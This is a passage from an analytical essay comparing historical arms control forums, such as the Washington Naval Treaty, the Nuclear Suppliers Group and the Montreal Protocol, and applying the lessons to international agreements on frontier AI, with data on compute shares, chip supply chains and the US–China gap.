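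As evidence that this could work, Miotto cites sixteen voluntary cybersecurity measures that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016. These show that rivals can agree on such steps, but he does not show how well the states have kept to them. His proposal covers only narrow military uses of AI in equipment such as tanks and aircraft. It excludes nuclear command systems and would not cover the general-purpose models that companies build.

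The main objection is that the Vienna Document was negotiated in a setting that no longer exists. Two alliances faced each other across a known front line, and their armies took weeks to assemble. The United States and Russia belong to the OSCE, but China, which FIIA regards as a front-runner in AI alongside the United States, does not. A tank demonstration also remains informative for years, whereas an army could change an autonomous vehicle's software the day after the visitors left.

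Miotto concedes much of this. He does not expect the OSCE states to update the document soon, because Russia's war against Ukraine has destroyed the necessary trust, and he acknowledges that current discussions mainly involve like-minded countries. But he argues that states can copy individual measures without reviving the whole system. That seems reasonable for accidents, where both sides want to avoid an unintended war. The document offers much less protection against a government that plans to attack. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine invoked its chapter on risk reduction and asked Russia to explain the troops massing near the border. Russia did not explain them and invaded thirteen days later.

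## Security forums that did not rest on two blocs

Agreements among several independent powers can test whether a forum needs two dominant ones, which the Cold War cases could not. The clearest early case is the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where five countries agreed to limit their battleships.

### Five navies at Washington

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building large warships, and Britain felt obliged to keep up. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) puts financial worries first among the reasons for stopping. The fear the governments shared was largely about cost. France and Italy had war damage to repair, and the American economy had fallen into recession. Voters also blamed the last arms race for the war.

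Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference by proposing that nobody build a capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years. The American, British and Japanese fleets would stay in a ratio of 10:10:6, and Hughes specified which existing ships to scrap, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) describes these three countries as the only major naval powers left and says they decided the outcome. Britain wanted France and Italy included so that its navy would not be the only European one under a limit, and each accepted a limit of about a third of the American tonnage.

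Japan's share was the hard part, because its navy wanted 70% of American strength rather than 60%. Planners of the time commonly assumed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 67% larger than Japan's if Japan's share were 60%, but only 43% larger if it were 70%. Both navies knew that, by that rule, the United States would win a war in the western Pacific at the lower Japanese share and lose it at the higher one.

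No ratio could satisfy both, so the negotiators brought in another issue. Japan accepted 60% in return for an agreement that all three powers would build no further fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this left Japan dominant in the western Pacific, and that Hughes gave up little because Congress would not have paid for the bases. Britain accepted equality with the United States, even though its existing fleet was 47% stronger by the Japanese delegation's count, because a continued race would have left it in third place. The three powers were thus able to resolve a conflict over relative gains once they had more than one thing to trade.

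The alliance between Britain and Japan, in place since 1902, was an obstacle because the United States objected to its continuing. The conference replaced it with a promise by four powers to respect each other's possessions in the Pacific.

Battleships were suited to a treaty limit because each took years to build in one of a few large shipyards, and foreign attachés could count them in harbour, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Governments also ordered and paid for the ships, so they could cancel them without persuading a company to give up a market. Their control over their admirals was weaker. Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, was an admiral and the serving navy minister, and he overrode his officers' protests. He died in 1923, and by 1930 opponents in the navy were challenging the treaty.

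Competition meanwhile moved to ships that the treaty restricted less or not at all. The conference had reached no agreement on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. It limited total carrier tonnage to 135,000 each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, but these allowances were mostly unused, while the battleship allowances were nearly full. Governments therefore converted hulls they would otherwise have scrapped into carriers, including the *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Somogyi and Blanton think the treaty did much to encourage the carrier's rise.

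A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit the smaller ships, but another in London in 1930 succeeded. By then some Italian and Japanese cruisers were heavier than the rules allowed, which was harder to detect than an extra battleship. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and was free of all limits when the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. This open withdrawal, rather than hidden violations, brought the system down. Japan's government had come to see expansion as the best route to security, one of the beliefs that Jervis considers fatal to mutual restraint.

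Parties to the Washington treaty had to give two years' notice before leaving, which gave the others time to respond. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends only four months' notice for an AI agreement, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and signatories might need to leave quickly if an outsider began catching up.

### Sixty states at Geneva

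The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. About sixty states attended, including all five from Washington, and they tried to limit armies and air forces as well as navies. They had not agreed on any limits by the time the conference petered out in 1934.

The central dispute was between France and Germany, and even a conference of five states would have faced it. The Treaty of Versailles had restricted Germany to an army of 100,000, and Germany demanded equal treatment. France would not reduce its own army without firm guarantees of help against Germany. The German delegation walked out in 1932, came back when the other powers accepted equality in principle, and left for good in October 1933, after Hitler had come to power.

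The subject was also much harder to negotiate than battleships. Delegates tried to avoid arguing over numbers by banning "offensive" weapons, but tended to classify their own weapons as defensive. Britain and the United States defended the battleship and wanted to abolish the submarine, which countries with weaker fleets saw as their protection. Reservists, paramilitary groups and civilian aircraft added to a country's strength in ways outsiders could not easily count.

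The Geneva conference is therefore weak evidence against wide membership. It more strongly suggests that the same governments can agree to limit one kind of weapon and fail to limit another, although the Depression and Japan's invasion of Manchuria had made any agreement less likely by 1932.

### Nuclear suppliers across the Cold War divide

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. The next year seven suppliers began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017) notes that they included nearly all the states able to build nuclear weapons from scratch. Capability was thus highly concentrated in the group, partly by choice. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents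 Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) shows that Kissinger, the American secretary of state, could have had a large, public conference but preferred a small, quiet one.

The Soviet Union was surprisingly easy to recruit. It regretted the nuclear help it had given China in the 1950s, and it agreed to attend before France did. France had refused to sign the NPT and did not want to look like part of a cartel of nuclear "haves". West Germany would not come without France, and American officials doubted that Japan would either. To persuade France to join, Kissinger promised decisions by consensus, confidential meetings and no interference with contracts already signed.

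The guidelines that the seven agreed in November 1975 required IAEA safeguards, such as inspections, on listed exports. They also required restraint in selling the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Canada wanted buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, not just the imported ones. France refused, and West Germany later opposed the idea too. The United States thus had more trouble with its allies than with the Soviet Union, which counts against the theory that alliances reduce the number of parties to persuade.

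Seven more states joined in 1976, but disagreements over what to do next, including these "full-scope" safeguards, stopped the meetings in 1978, though the guidelines remained in use. The group revived after the 1991 Gulf War revealed how much equipment Iraq had imported for a secret weapons programme. In 1992 it adopted full-scope safeguards and extended its controls to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and nuclear uses. *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023), a summary of a British file, counts 29 members by June 1993. The group adopted its strictest rules after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it had several times its original membership.

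The Nuclear Suppliers Group later lost some control over its members' sales, as large suppliers began to want exceptions. The 1992 rule should have stopped sales to India, but Russia sold it reactors, citing a 1988 agreement, and fuel, claiming that safety required it. The United States then led the campaign for an exemption for India, which the group granted in 2008. China had joined the group in 2004. In 2006, Pakistani officials said China would sell Pakistan more reactors but would not announce this until the American deal with India was approved. China announced the sale of two in 2010, over American objections.

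*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* attributes this decline to several causes, including the end of bipolarity, hopes of a boom in reactor sales and a larger membership. The larger membership seems to explain the rule-bending least well, because the offenders were major suppliers, and small members such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the rule's firmest defenders. Adding members does make new decisions harder, since all 48 must agree. India has been trying to join for over a decade, and in early 2026 the EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* still described China as the main obstacle.

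The Nuclear Suppliers Group does not check whether its members follow its guidelines. Instead, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), members tell each other about exports they have refused, so that a buyer turned down by one supplier cannot simply try the next. Members have shared less of this information as tensions between them have grown. But the group still constrains exports, and officials from member governments have said they are confident that no member would knowingly supply a weapons programme.

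### Missiles and a growing number of makers

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*. Unlike the nuclear suppliers, they were all on one side of the Cold War, so the regime's early record cannot show whether rivals would cooperate.

An Arms Control Association assessment quoted by the Foreign Policy Association credits the regime with slowing or stopping several missile programmes, including one that Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ran together. The founders could also use membership as an inducement: Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining.

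Admitting more suppliers closed some gaps but also brought in disputes. Russia joined in 1995 and soon faced accusations of breaking the guidelines with exports to India and Iran. Members stretched their own rules to admit Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without requiring them to give up offensive missiles. China has followed the guidelines voluntarily since 2004 but is still not a member. SIPRI (2022) found that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, made an already fragile consensus even harder to reach.

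*Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) reported that three states had cruise missiles in 1987 and 23 states and one armed group had them by 2021. This spread doesn't prove that the regime failed, because its members may own missiles and nobody knows how many countries would have them without it. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* argued that the norm had held up for three decades and would survive North Korea and Iran. Still, every new producer is another potential supplier, and the regime cannot punish even its own members.

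According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), arms control agreements are generally harder to hold together when more actors can obtain a technology and when one defection gives others a reason to follow. The reactor sales to India and Pakistan are a good example of one defection prompting another.

### Limits on what companies make

At the Washington Naval Conference, governments gave up ships they had ordered themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol also required governments to restrict private companies.

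The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states to destroy any they have. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared stocks, but the ability to make the weapons was spread much more widely, because thousands of civilian plants handle chemicals that could go into one. Negotiators sorted these chemicals into three lists and put the tightest controls on those with the fewest peaceful uses, which spared most of the industry from the strictest rules.

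Western chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They wanted to protect their trade secrets, avoid any association with poison gas, and keep the export markets they could lose if their country stayed out. The Convention lets a plant shield sensitive equipment from inspectors.

Each party must also make the Convention's bans binding on people and companies under its own law, and set up a national authority to deal with the inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. This can take time even where a government has all the power it needs. The United States ratified in 1997 but had no rules for commercial plants until the end of 1999, so their inspections began only in 2000. Congress also allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

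By July 2023 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. But investigators established that Syria continued to use chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The other parties suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield Syria.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of governments phasing out a profitable product, though it protects the ozone layer and so is not a security agreement in the usual sense. A few firms, mostly in industrial countries, made nearly all the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and the American company DuPont made about a quarter.

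These companies had long resisted regulation, but by 1986 American producers expected strict rules at home, and their lobby backed an international limit that would also bind foreign competitors. In 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The original Protocol called for cuts of half by the end of the century, but in 1990 the parties agreed to a complete phase-out. They also created a fund to help poorer countries, which had ten extra years to comply. Governments made the cuts through domestic production quotas, taxes and bans, and the Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

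Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was unusually easy to observe because CFCs accumulate in the air, where scientists could measure them without permission to inspect factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and researchers soon used air measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Parties have now phased out nearly 99% of the substances the Protocol controls.

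Substitutes help to explain why the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Washington naval limits became less effective over time. Companies could serve the protocol's purpose by replacing CFCs with chemicals that did less damage to the ozone layer, but navies could defeat the purpose of the Washington limits by replacing battleships with carriers, which were at least as useful in war.

### Consensus among many states

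The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the main standing body for negotiating arms control treaties. Its 65 members must all agree even on the agenda. It last negotiated a treaty in 1996, a ban on all nuclear tests. India refused its consent, so supporters had to take the text to the UN General Assembly.

The same body had completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under that rule in 1992. It had about forty members then and admitted 23 more in June 1996. The timing suggests that size mattered, but the subject had also changed, to a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. In 2009 the members agreed to start negotiating the ban, but Pakistan then blocked the talks on its own, and no bloc leader could persuade it to agree. Pakistan feared that a halt in production would lock in India's advantage in nuclear material. It complained that the suppliers' exemption of 2008 had added to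 that advantage by letting India import fuel for its civilian reactors and save its own uranium for weapons.

The United Nations has had more success getting states to agree about cyberattacks. It set up a series of expert groups of 15 to 25 states, including the United States, Russia and China. The first ended without a report in 2005. In 2015, a group of 20 agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure. A group of 25 failed in 2017 because its members disagreed about how international law applies. But in March 2021 a working group open to every UN member adopted a report by consensus, and in 2025 its successor agreed to create a permanent forum.

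The larger group succeeded where a smaller one had failed, but its task was modest. It mostly restated norms that governments had already endorsed and could ignore without penalty. In December 2015, a few months after the experts agreed on their norm about infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, and Russia denied responsibility. The origin of a cyberattack is hard to prove in public, so the norms depend on states restraining themselves.

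### What Wasil and colleagues infer

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five cases for lessons about AI: the IAEA, the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime for exports of arms and dual-use goods. For each, it describes the purpose, powers, governance and an instance of non-compliance. Its main conclusion is that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification as a foundation.

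Their own cases do not support a claim that strong, because states agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention, and later to Wassenaar, without any system of verification. There is better evidence that compliance requires verification. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees, and the Convention had no means of detecting it. Defectors exposed it from 1989 onwards.

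But outsiders also exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, in 2002, although Iran was under IAEA inspection. IAEA inspectors could then go to Iran, establish that it had broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody a comparable right to investigate. These two cases suggest that inspectors may be more useful for testing an accusation than for making the first discovery.

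Wasil and colleagues also consider the power to demand short-notice "challenge" inspections crucial to the chemical weapons regime. But no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The power may have deterred cheating, or governments may have found it too provocative to use.

The United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons in 2001. The paper's summary attributes this to worries about trade secrets, while its case study says that Washington doubted the plan would catch cheats. American officials made both complaints, and it would have been hard to satisfy both, since more intrusive inspections catch more cheating but also expose more secrets.

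The study is also limited because all five cases are arrangements that states managed to create. It can compare how existing institutions perform, but it cannot show why some negotiations produce an institution and others, such as those in Geneva in the 1930s, do not.

### The forums compared

The table rates thirteen forums and agreements against the six conditions. "State authority" means the state's authority over whoever held the capability, usually an army or a company. Every forum met, so the last column records whether it reached agreement, followed by compliance and duration. The entries are rough judgements made knowing how each case ended.

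| Forum or agreement | Two powers | Defined alliances | Few holders | State authority | Shared fear | Observable compliance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Agreed; mostly kept; lapsed in 1936 |
| World Disarmament Conference, 1932–34 | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No agreement |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No agreement |
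| NPT, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Agreed; kept better on spread than on disarmament; in force |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Agreed; large Soviet violation; in force |
| Vienna troop talks (MBFR), 1973–89 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No agreement |
| Helsinki and Stockholm rules, 1975–86 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed; mostly kept; outlived the blocs |
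| Nuclear suppliers, from 1975 | At first | Partly | At first | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Agreed; later exceptions; still meets |
| Missile regime, from 1987 | No | One side only | At first | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Agreed; unevenly kept; still meets |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed; kept; in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Fading | Fading | Weapons only | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Agreed; mostly kept; in force |
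| Conference on Disarmament, since 1996 | No | No | Yes, for weapons material | Yes | No | Partly | No agreement; still meets |
| UN cyber groups, since 2004 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Agreed on norms; often ignored; continues |

The Washington treaty and the Montreal Protocol achieved both agreement and compliance without bipolarity, so it is not necessary for either. The Vienna troop talks were bipolar, but that was not enough to produce an agreement. The record is much the same for defined alliances, and the negotiators at Washington had to dissolve one to reach agreement.

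Observable compliance comes closest to separating success from failure. Parties mostly kept their agreements when compliance was clearly observable, but when it clearly was not, they either failed to agree or at least one major state ignored the agreement. Observability is partly a result of negotiation, though, because governments can choose to limit things that others can see. The comparison may also overstate its importance, since governments that intend to comply have less reason to object to being watched.

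A few states held most of the capability in most of the successes, but also in the failed Baruch Plan and the stalled talks on weapons material. When there are few holders, any one of them can block an agreement. Shared fear alone doesn't reliably predict agreement either. The Washington powers reached a deal though they worried mainly about money, while European governments failed to reach one in 1932 though many of their citizens feared air attack.

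Governments had authority over what they were negotiating about in almost every case, including the failures, because most of these forums dealt with weapons that governments owned. The main evidence on private companies comes from the Montreal Protocol and the chemical industry, and in both cases the companies came to see advantages in a common rule. The historical record therefore offers little evidence on how a government can restrain powerful firms against their will.

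None of the six conditions helps much to predict how long an agreement will last. When Japan decided to leave the Washington treaty, still only a few countries had the ships it limited, and those ships were still easy to see.

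## Who holds frontier AI capability

Five American companies build most frontier AI systems: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Their closest rivals are Chinese. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

The eleven frontier AI developers, based in two countries, are a small group by historical standards, though the frontier has no agreed boundary and some of the eleven are well behind the others. Five states accepted limits on their navies at Washington in 1922, and seven founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Most holders of AI capability, however, are private companies, and several rent their equipment from other private companies, so the number of holders depends heavily on what one counts.

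Countries other than the United States and China play little part in the largest AI projects. Poleg, a writer who charts a database of notable AI models, totals the estimated computing power used to train them each year and finds that these two countries account for nearly all of it. The database covers only selected models and doesn't show what everyone else does with AI, but that matters less here because an agreement on frontier systems would probably limit large training runs.

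### Computing power by country and by owner

Researchers usually measure computing power, or compute, in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same rated speed. For more than a year the standard figures came from Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, who in April 2025 put about three quarters of measured AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI gave the same split for May 2025 and found that Germany, Japan and France, traditional leaders in supercomputing, had become marginal. These figures come from lists of known computer clusters, and China discloses little about its clusters, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures of this kind as lower bounds. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, still gives shares of 75% and 15%.

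Newer estimates track chips instead of clusters. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 was in the United States and about 10% was in China, including chips made in China. The American share has barely changed from earlier estimates. China's appears smaller, but the change of method could explain that.

Counting by owner lowers China's share further. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips, by computing power, at the end of 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures it in gigawatts of electricity and puts the share at about 11%, presumably because the chips in Chinese data centres do less computing per watt. China's share would therefore be about twice as large under a treaty that capped data centres'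 electricity supply as under one that capped their computing power.

The 5% also leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI collected allegations of diverted or missing chips that add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what China had legally imported or produced by the end of 2025, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. The true amount of smuggling is very uncertain. Epoch AI puts it between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Google's roughly 5 million H100 equivalents are about a quarter of the world's total, which is therefore around 20 million. China's share would then be 6% without smuggled chips, 9% with the median estimate and 14% with the highest, which is still far behind the United States.

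Inside the United States, ownership of AI compute is concentrated in a few companies, not all of them known for building AI models. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about five times as much as all Chinese companies combined. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, although their share is growing. A government that wanted to limit training would therefore have to deal with the companies that own the compute as well as the developers that rent it.

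### How many holders that makes

The effective number of countries measures how concentrated a set of shares is. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Ten countries with equal shares give an effective number of 10, and one country holding everything gives 1. With the 2025 shares of 75% and 15%, and the remaining 10% counted as one country, the squares add up to 0.5625 + 0.0225 + 0.01 = 0.595, so the effective number is about 1.7.

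| What is counted | Shares (%) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by country, 2025 | 75, 15, rest 10 | 1.7 |
| Compute by country, chips since 2022 | 72, 10, rest 18 | 1.8 |
| AI investment, three largest countries, 2013–24 | 76, 19, 5 | 1.6 |
| Notable AI models, two leading countries | 80, 20 | 1.5 |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | Google 25, four others 46, China 5, rest 24 | 5.7 to 8.5 |

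The model shares use a count of 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, cited in He and Heeks's *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*. The investment shares use figures from Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), which gives $471 billion for the United States, $119 billion for China and $28 billion for Britain. The last row assumes that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle split their 46% equally and that Chinese companies act as one owner. The lower figure assumes that all remaining owners are a single company, and the higher one assumes that they are many tiny companies.

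The effective number can be close to two even when there is only one major power. If one country had 72% of the world's compute and 28 others had 1% each, the effective number would be 1.9. Similarly, the slight rise from 1.7 to 1.8 comes from the share held by countries other than the United States and China.

Model counts give a small model the same weight as one that cost a hundred times more to train, and this count covers only two countries, so its effective number could not have exceeded two. Counting companies suggests a group of six to nine. The difference matters for a forum's design because two governments might be able to agree on a limit on the total stock of chips, but rules about how developers test or release their models would have to reach every company at the frontier, including competitors in the same country.

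### Where chips and money come from

The supply of chips is even more concentrated than their ownership, and much of it lies outside both leading countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI compute to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. These three American companies design their chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two South Korean companies and one American one make nearly all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks the parts of this chain that are under strain, which are advanced logic, memory and the packaging that joins them.

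Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea therefore matter to any limit on hardware, although none of them has a developer among the eleven. An outside supplier could undo such a limit, as in Oye's embargo, but Huawei, the obvious candidate for AI chips, is still a small producer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world.

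Smuggling weakens the embargo more than Huawei does. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with restricted chips reaching China through Malaysia, though two countries' trade statistics often disagree for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

China controls a bottleneck of its own in critical minerals. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share at around 60% of mining, 90% of processing and 94% of permanent magnets. Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in December 2024 in retaliation for chip controls. It has suspended its controls on rare earths, lithium-ion batteries and graphite anodes until 10 January 2027. Each side can thus hurt the other's industry, so either can offer to ease its controls or threaten to tighten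 them.

AI investment is more unevenly distributed than minerals. Al Majalla puts private AI investment in the United States at nearly $300 billion in 2025, while China was reportedly preparing a programme of $295 billion over five years, or $59 billion a year. This compares private spending with a state-backed programme, so it understates China's total spending, but probably not by enough to close the fivefold gap.

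### How long a lead lasts

World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, today's chips will provide 30% of the total in a year and about 0.3% in five years. A country's present share is therefore a poor guide to its share in a decade, which depends almost entirely on who gets the chips made between now and then. In 1922, by contrast, navies expected to keep a new battleship for twenty years.

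The United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If both stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, China will reach the current American level in roughly 20 months. Growth may be slowing, however. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the capacity of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both stocks grew at that rate, the lag would be about 26 months. The lag does not shrink as long as the two countries' shares stay the same, because American compute keeps growing too.

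Countries behind the frontier catch up much faster in models than in hardware. OpenAI previewed o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek responded unusually quickly, releasing R1, a competitive model that cost far less to train, four months later. According to Epoch AI's index of overall capability at the start of 2026, the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four months to fourteen.

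A country can be 20 months behind in compute but only seven months behind in models because followers need less compute than pioneers. Followers know which methods worked and can use better data. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several benchmarks. A small model can match a large one on several benchmarks and still be less capable in general, so benchmarks may understate how far behind a follower is.

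DeepSeek also published R1's parameters, making it an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. When developers in a country behind the frontier release their best models this way, anyone with the hardware is no further behind than that country.

This weakens the condition of concentrated capability for some agreements more than for others. Few actors can build the next frontier system, and this has stayed true as the systems have changed. An agreement to slow the frontier could therefore rely on concentration for as long as a few actors control the chip supply. An agreement to keep a particular dangerous skill, such as finding unknown software flaws, out of most people's reach could rely on it for perhaps a year before other developers could match the skill. After that, the agreement would need to cover far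 more parties or protect potential victims instead.

### Two poles, one leader or something else

The argument for two poles starts from the lead that the United States and China hold over every other country. They account for nearly all the training compute in Poleg's data, and both governments are separating their suppliers from each other's. Companies could freely mix American and Chinese components a few years ago, but according to Al Majalla, buyers increasingly have to choose one or the other. Al Majalla also notes that Britain, France, India and others built nuclear weapons without ending the dominance of the two superpowers. By analogy, national AI projects elsewhere might give their owners some protection without ending American and Chinese dominance.

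The size of the gap between the two leaders supports describing them instead as one dominant country and a follower. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications from before 2025, along with government and think-tank documents, and found that many critics thought China's capabilities had been exaggerated. The evidence included the lopsided count of notable models and the stock-market value of AI-related companies, which was about six and a half times higher in the United States in 2020. Americans had previously overestimated the Soviet Union, fearing a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist.

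He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018. In their account, it goes further than "AI race" because it presents the other country as a military enemy. Some critics they review suspect that technology firms and defence contractors encourage this framing because it wins them contracts and lighter regulation. Others worry that the framing is self-fulfilling, as each government arms against the threat it describes and researchers stop working together.

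Some of this evidence is out of date. The literature He and Heeks reviewed predates DeepSeek-R1, and one index they cite ranked China 23rd for government AI readiness, which is a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. But the gap in compute has, if anything, strengthened the critics' case. Their point about perception also matters, because if leaders in Washington and Beijing believe they are in a two-sided contest, they will worry about relative gains as Snidal's two rivals do, even with a seven-to-one difference in chips.

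That difference would make hardware limits awkward to negotiate. Freezing existing stocks would leave China with about a seventh of the American total, and Japan's navy thought three fifths of the American total was too little in 1922. China's government would have much the same reason as Stalin had in 1946 to catch up before signing. Limits on how developers use or release their models might be easier to accept, because China is closer to the United States in models than in hardware.

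Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, puts more weight on the middle powers, by which she means all wealthy and middle-income countries except the two leaders. As Al Majalla summarises her view, these countries can make strategic choices that reduce their dependence and keep them out of either camp. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, for example, plan to invest over £100 billion in AI, and the EU, India, Japan and South Korea are building up their industries too. Al Majalla compares the situation to the British and German dreadnought race before 1914, which was intense but took place among several great powers.

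Middle powers have leverage over chips, at least if the group includes Taiwan and the Netherlands, but very little over frontier models. He and Heeks want more research on middle powers' strategies, partly because a two-sided account leaves out countries whose interest in AI has nothing to do with the contest. Such countries could refuse to support an agreement or to enforce it against smugglers, even if they could not build a rival system.

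One could also treat the companies as powers. Google has a larger share of the world's compute than any country except the United States, since at most 28% is outside the US. But a company's chips are in some government's territory, and its staff can be imprisoned. Whether the company acts as an independent power depends on what that government can make it do.

### Allies, customers and countries that buy from both

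The closest thing to an American-led bloc in AI is Pax Silica, which the United States announced in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and the minerals used in them. On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed a declaration in San Francisco: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recognise the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure as essential to their economic security and resolve to set up working groups, according to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* lists five proposed groups, on subjects ranging from supply chains to the security of AI systems.

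Pax Silica has known participants and a clear leader, but it is a supply-chain partnership and has little in common with Cold War alliances. No participant has promised to let Washington negotiate on its behalf. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the San Francisco declaration, so the signatories lack both TSMC's factories and ASML's machines.

On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American chips through data centres in other countries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain American-related parties. They also need one for the United Arab Emirates, unless only preapproved companies are involved. Chip designers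 based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. Three of the nine countries that signed with the United States therefore faced new American restrictions within days.

This is strong evidence that the United States has leverage, because it controls something its partners need and, unlike NATO in its dealings with de Gaulle, can withhold it. But that power also gives partners reasons to look for alternatives. In June 2026 Washington briefly barred all foreigners, including British and Japanese as well as Chinese nationals, from two of Anthropic's models. The ban is unlikely to have reassured governments that depend on American AI, and allies that are reducing their dependence will be harder to persuade later.

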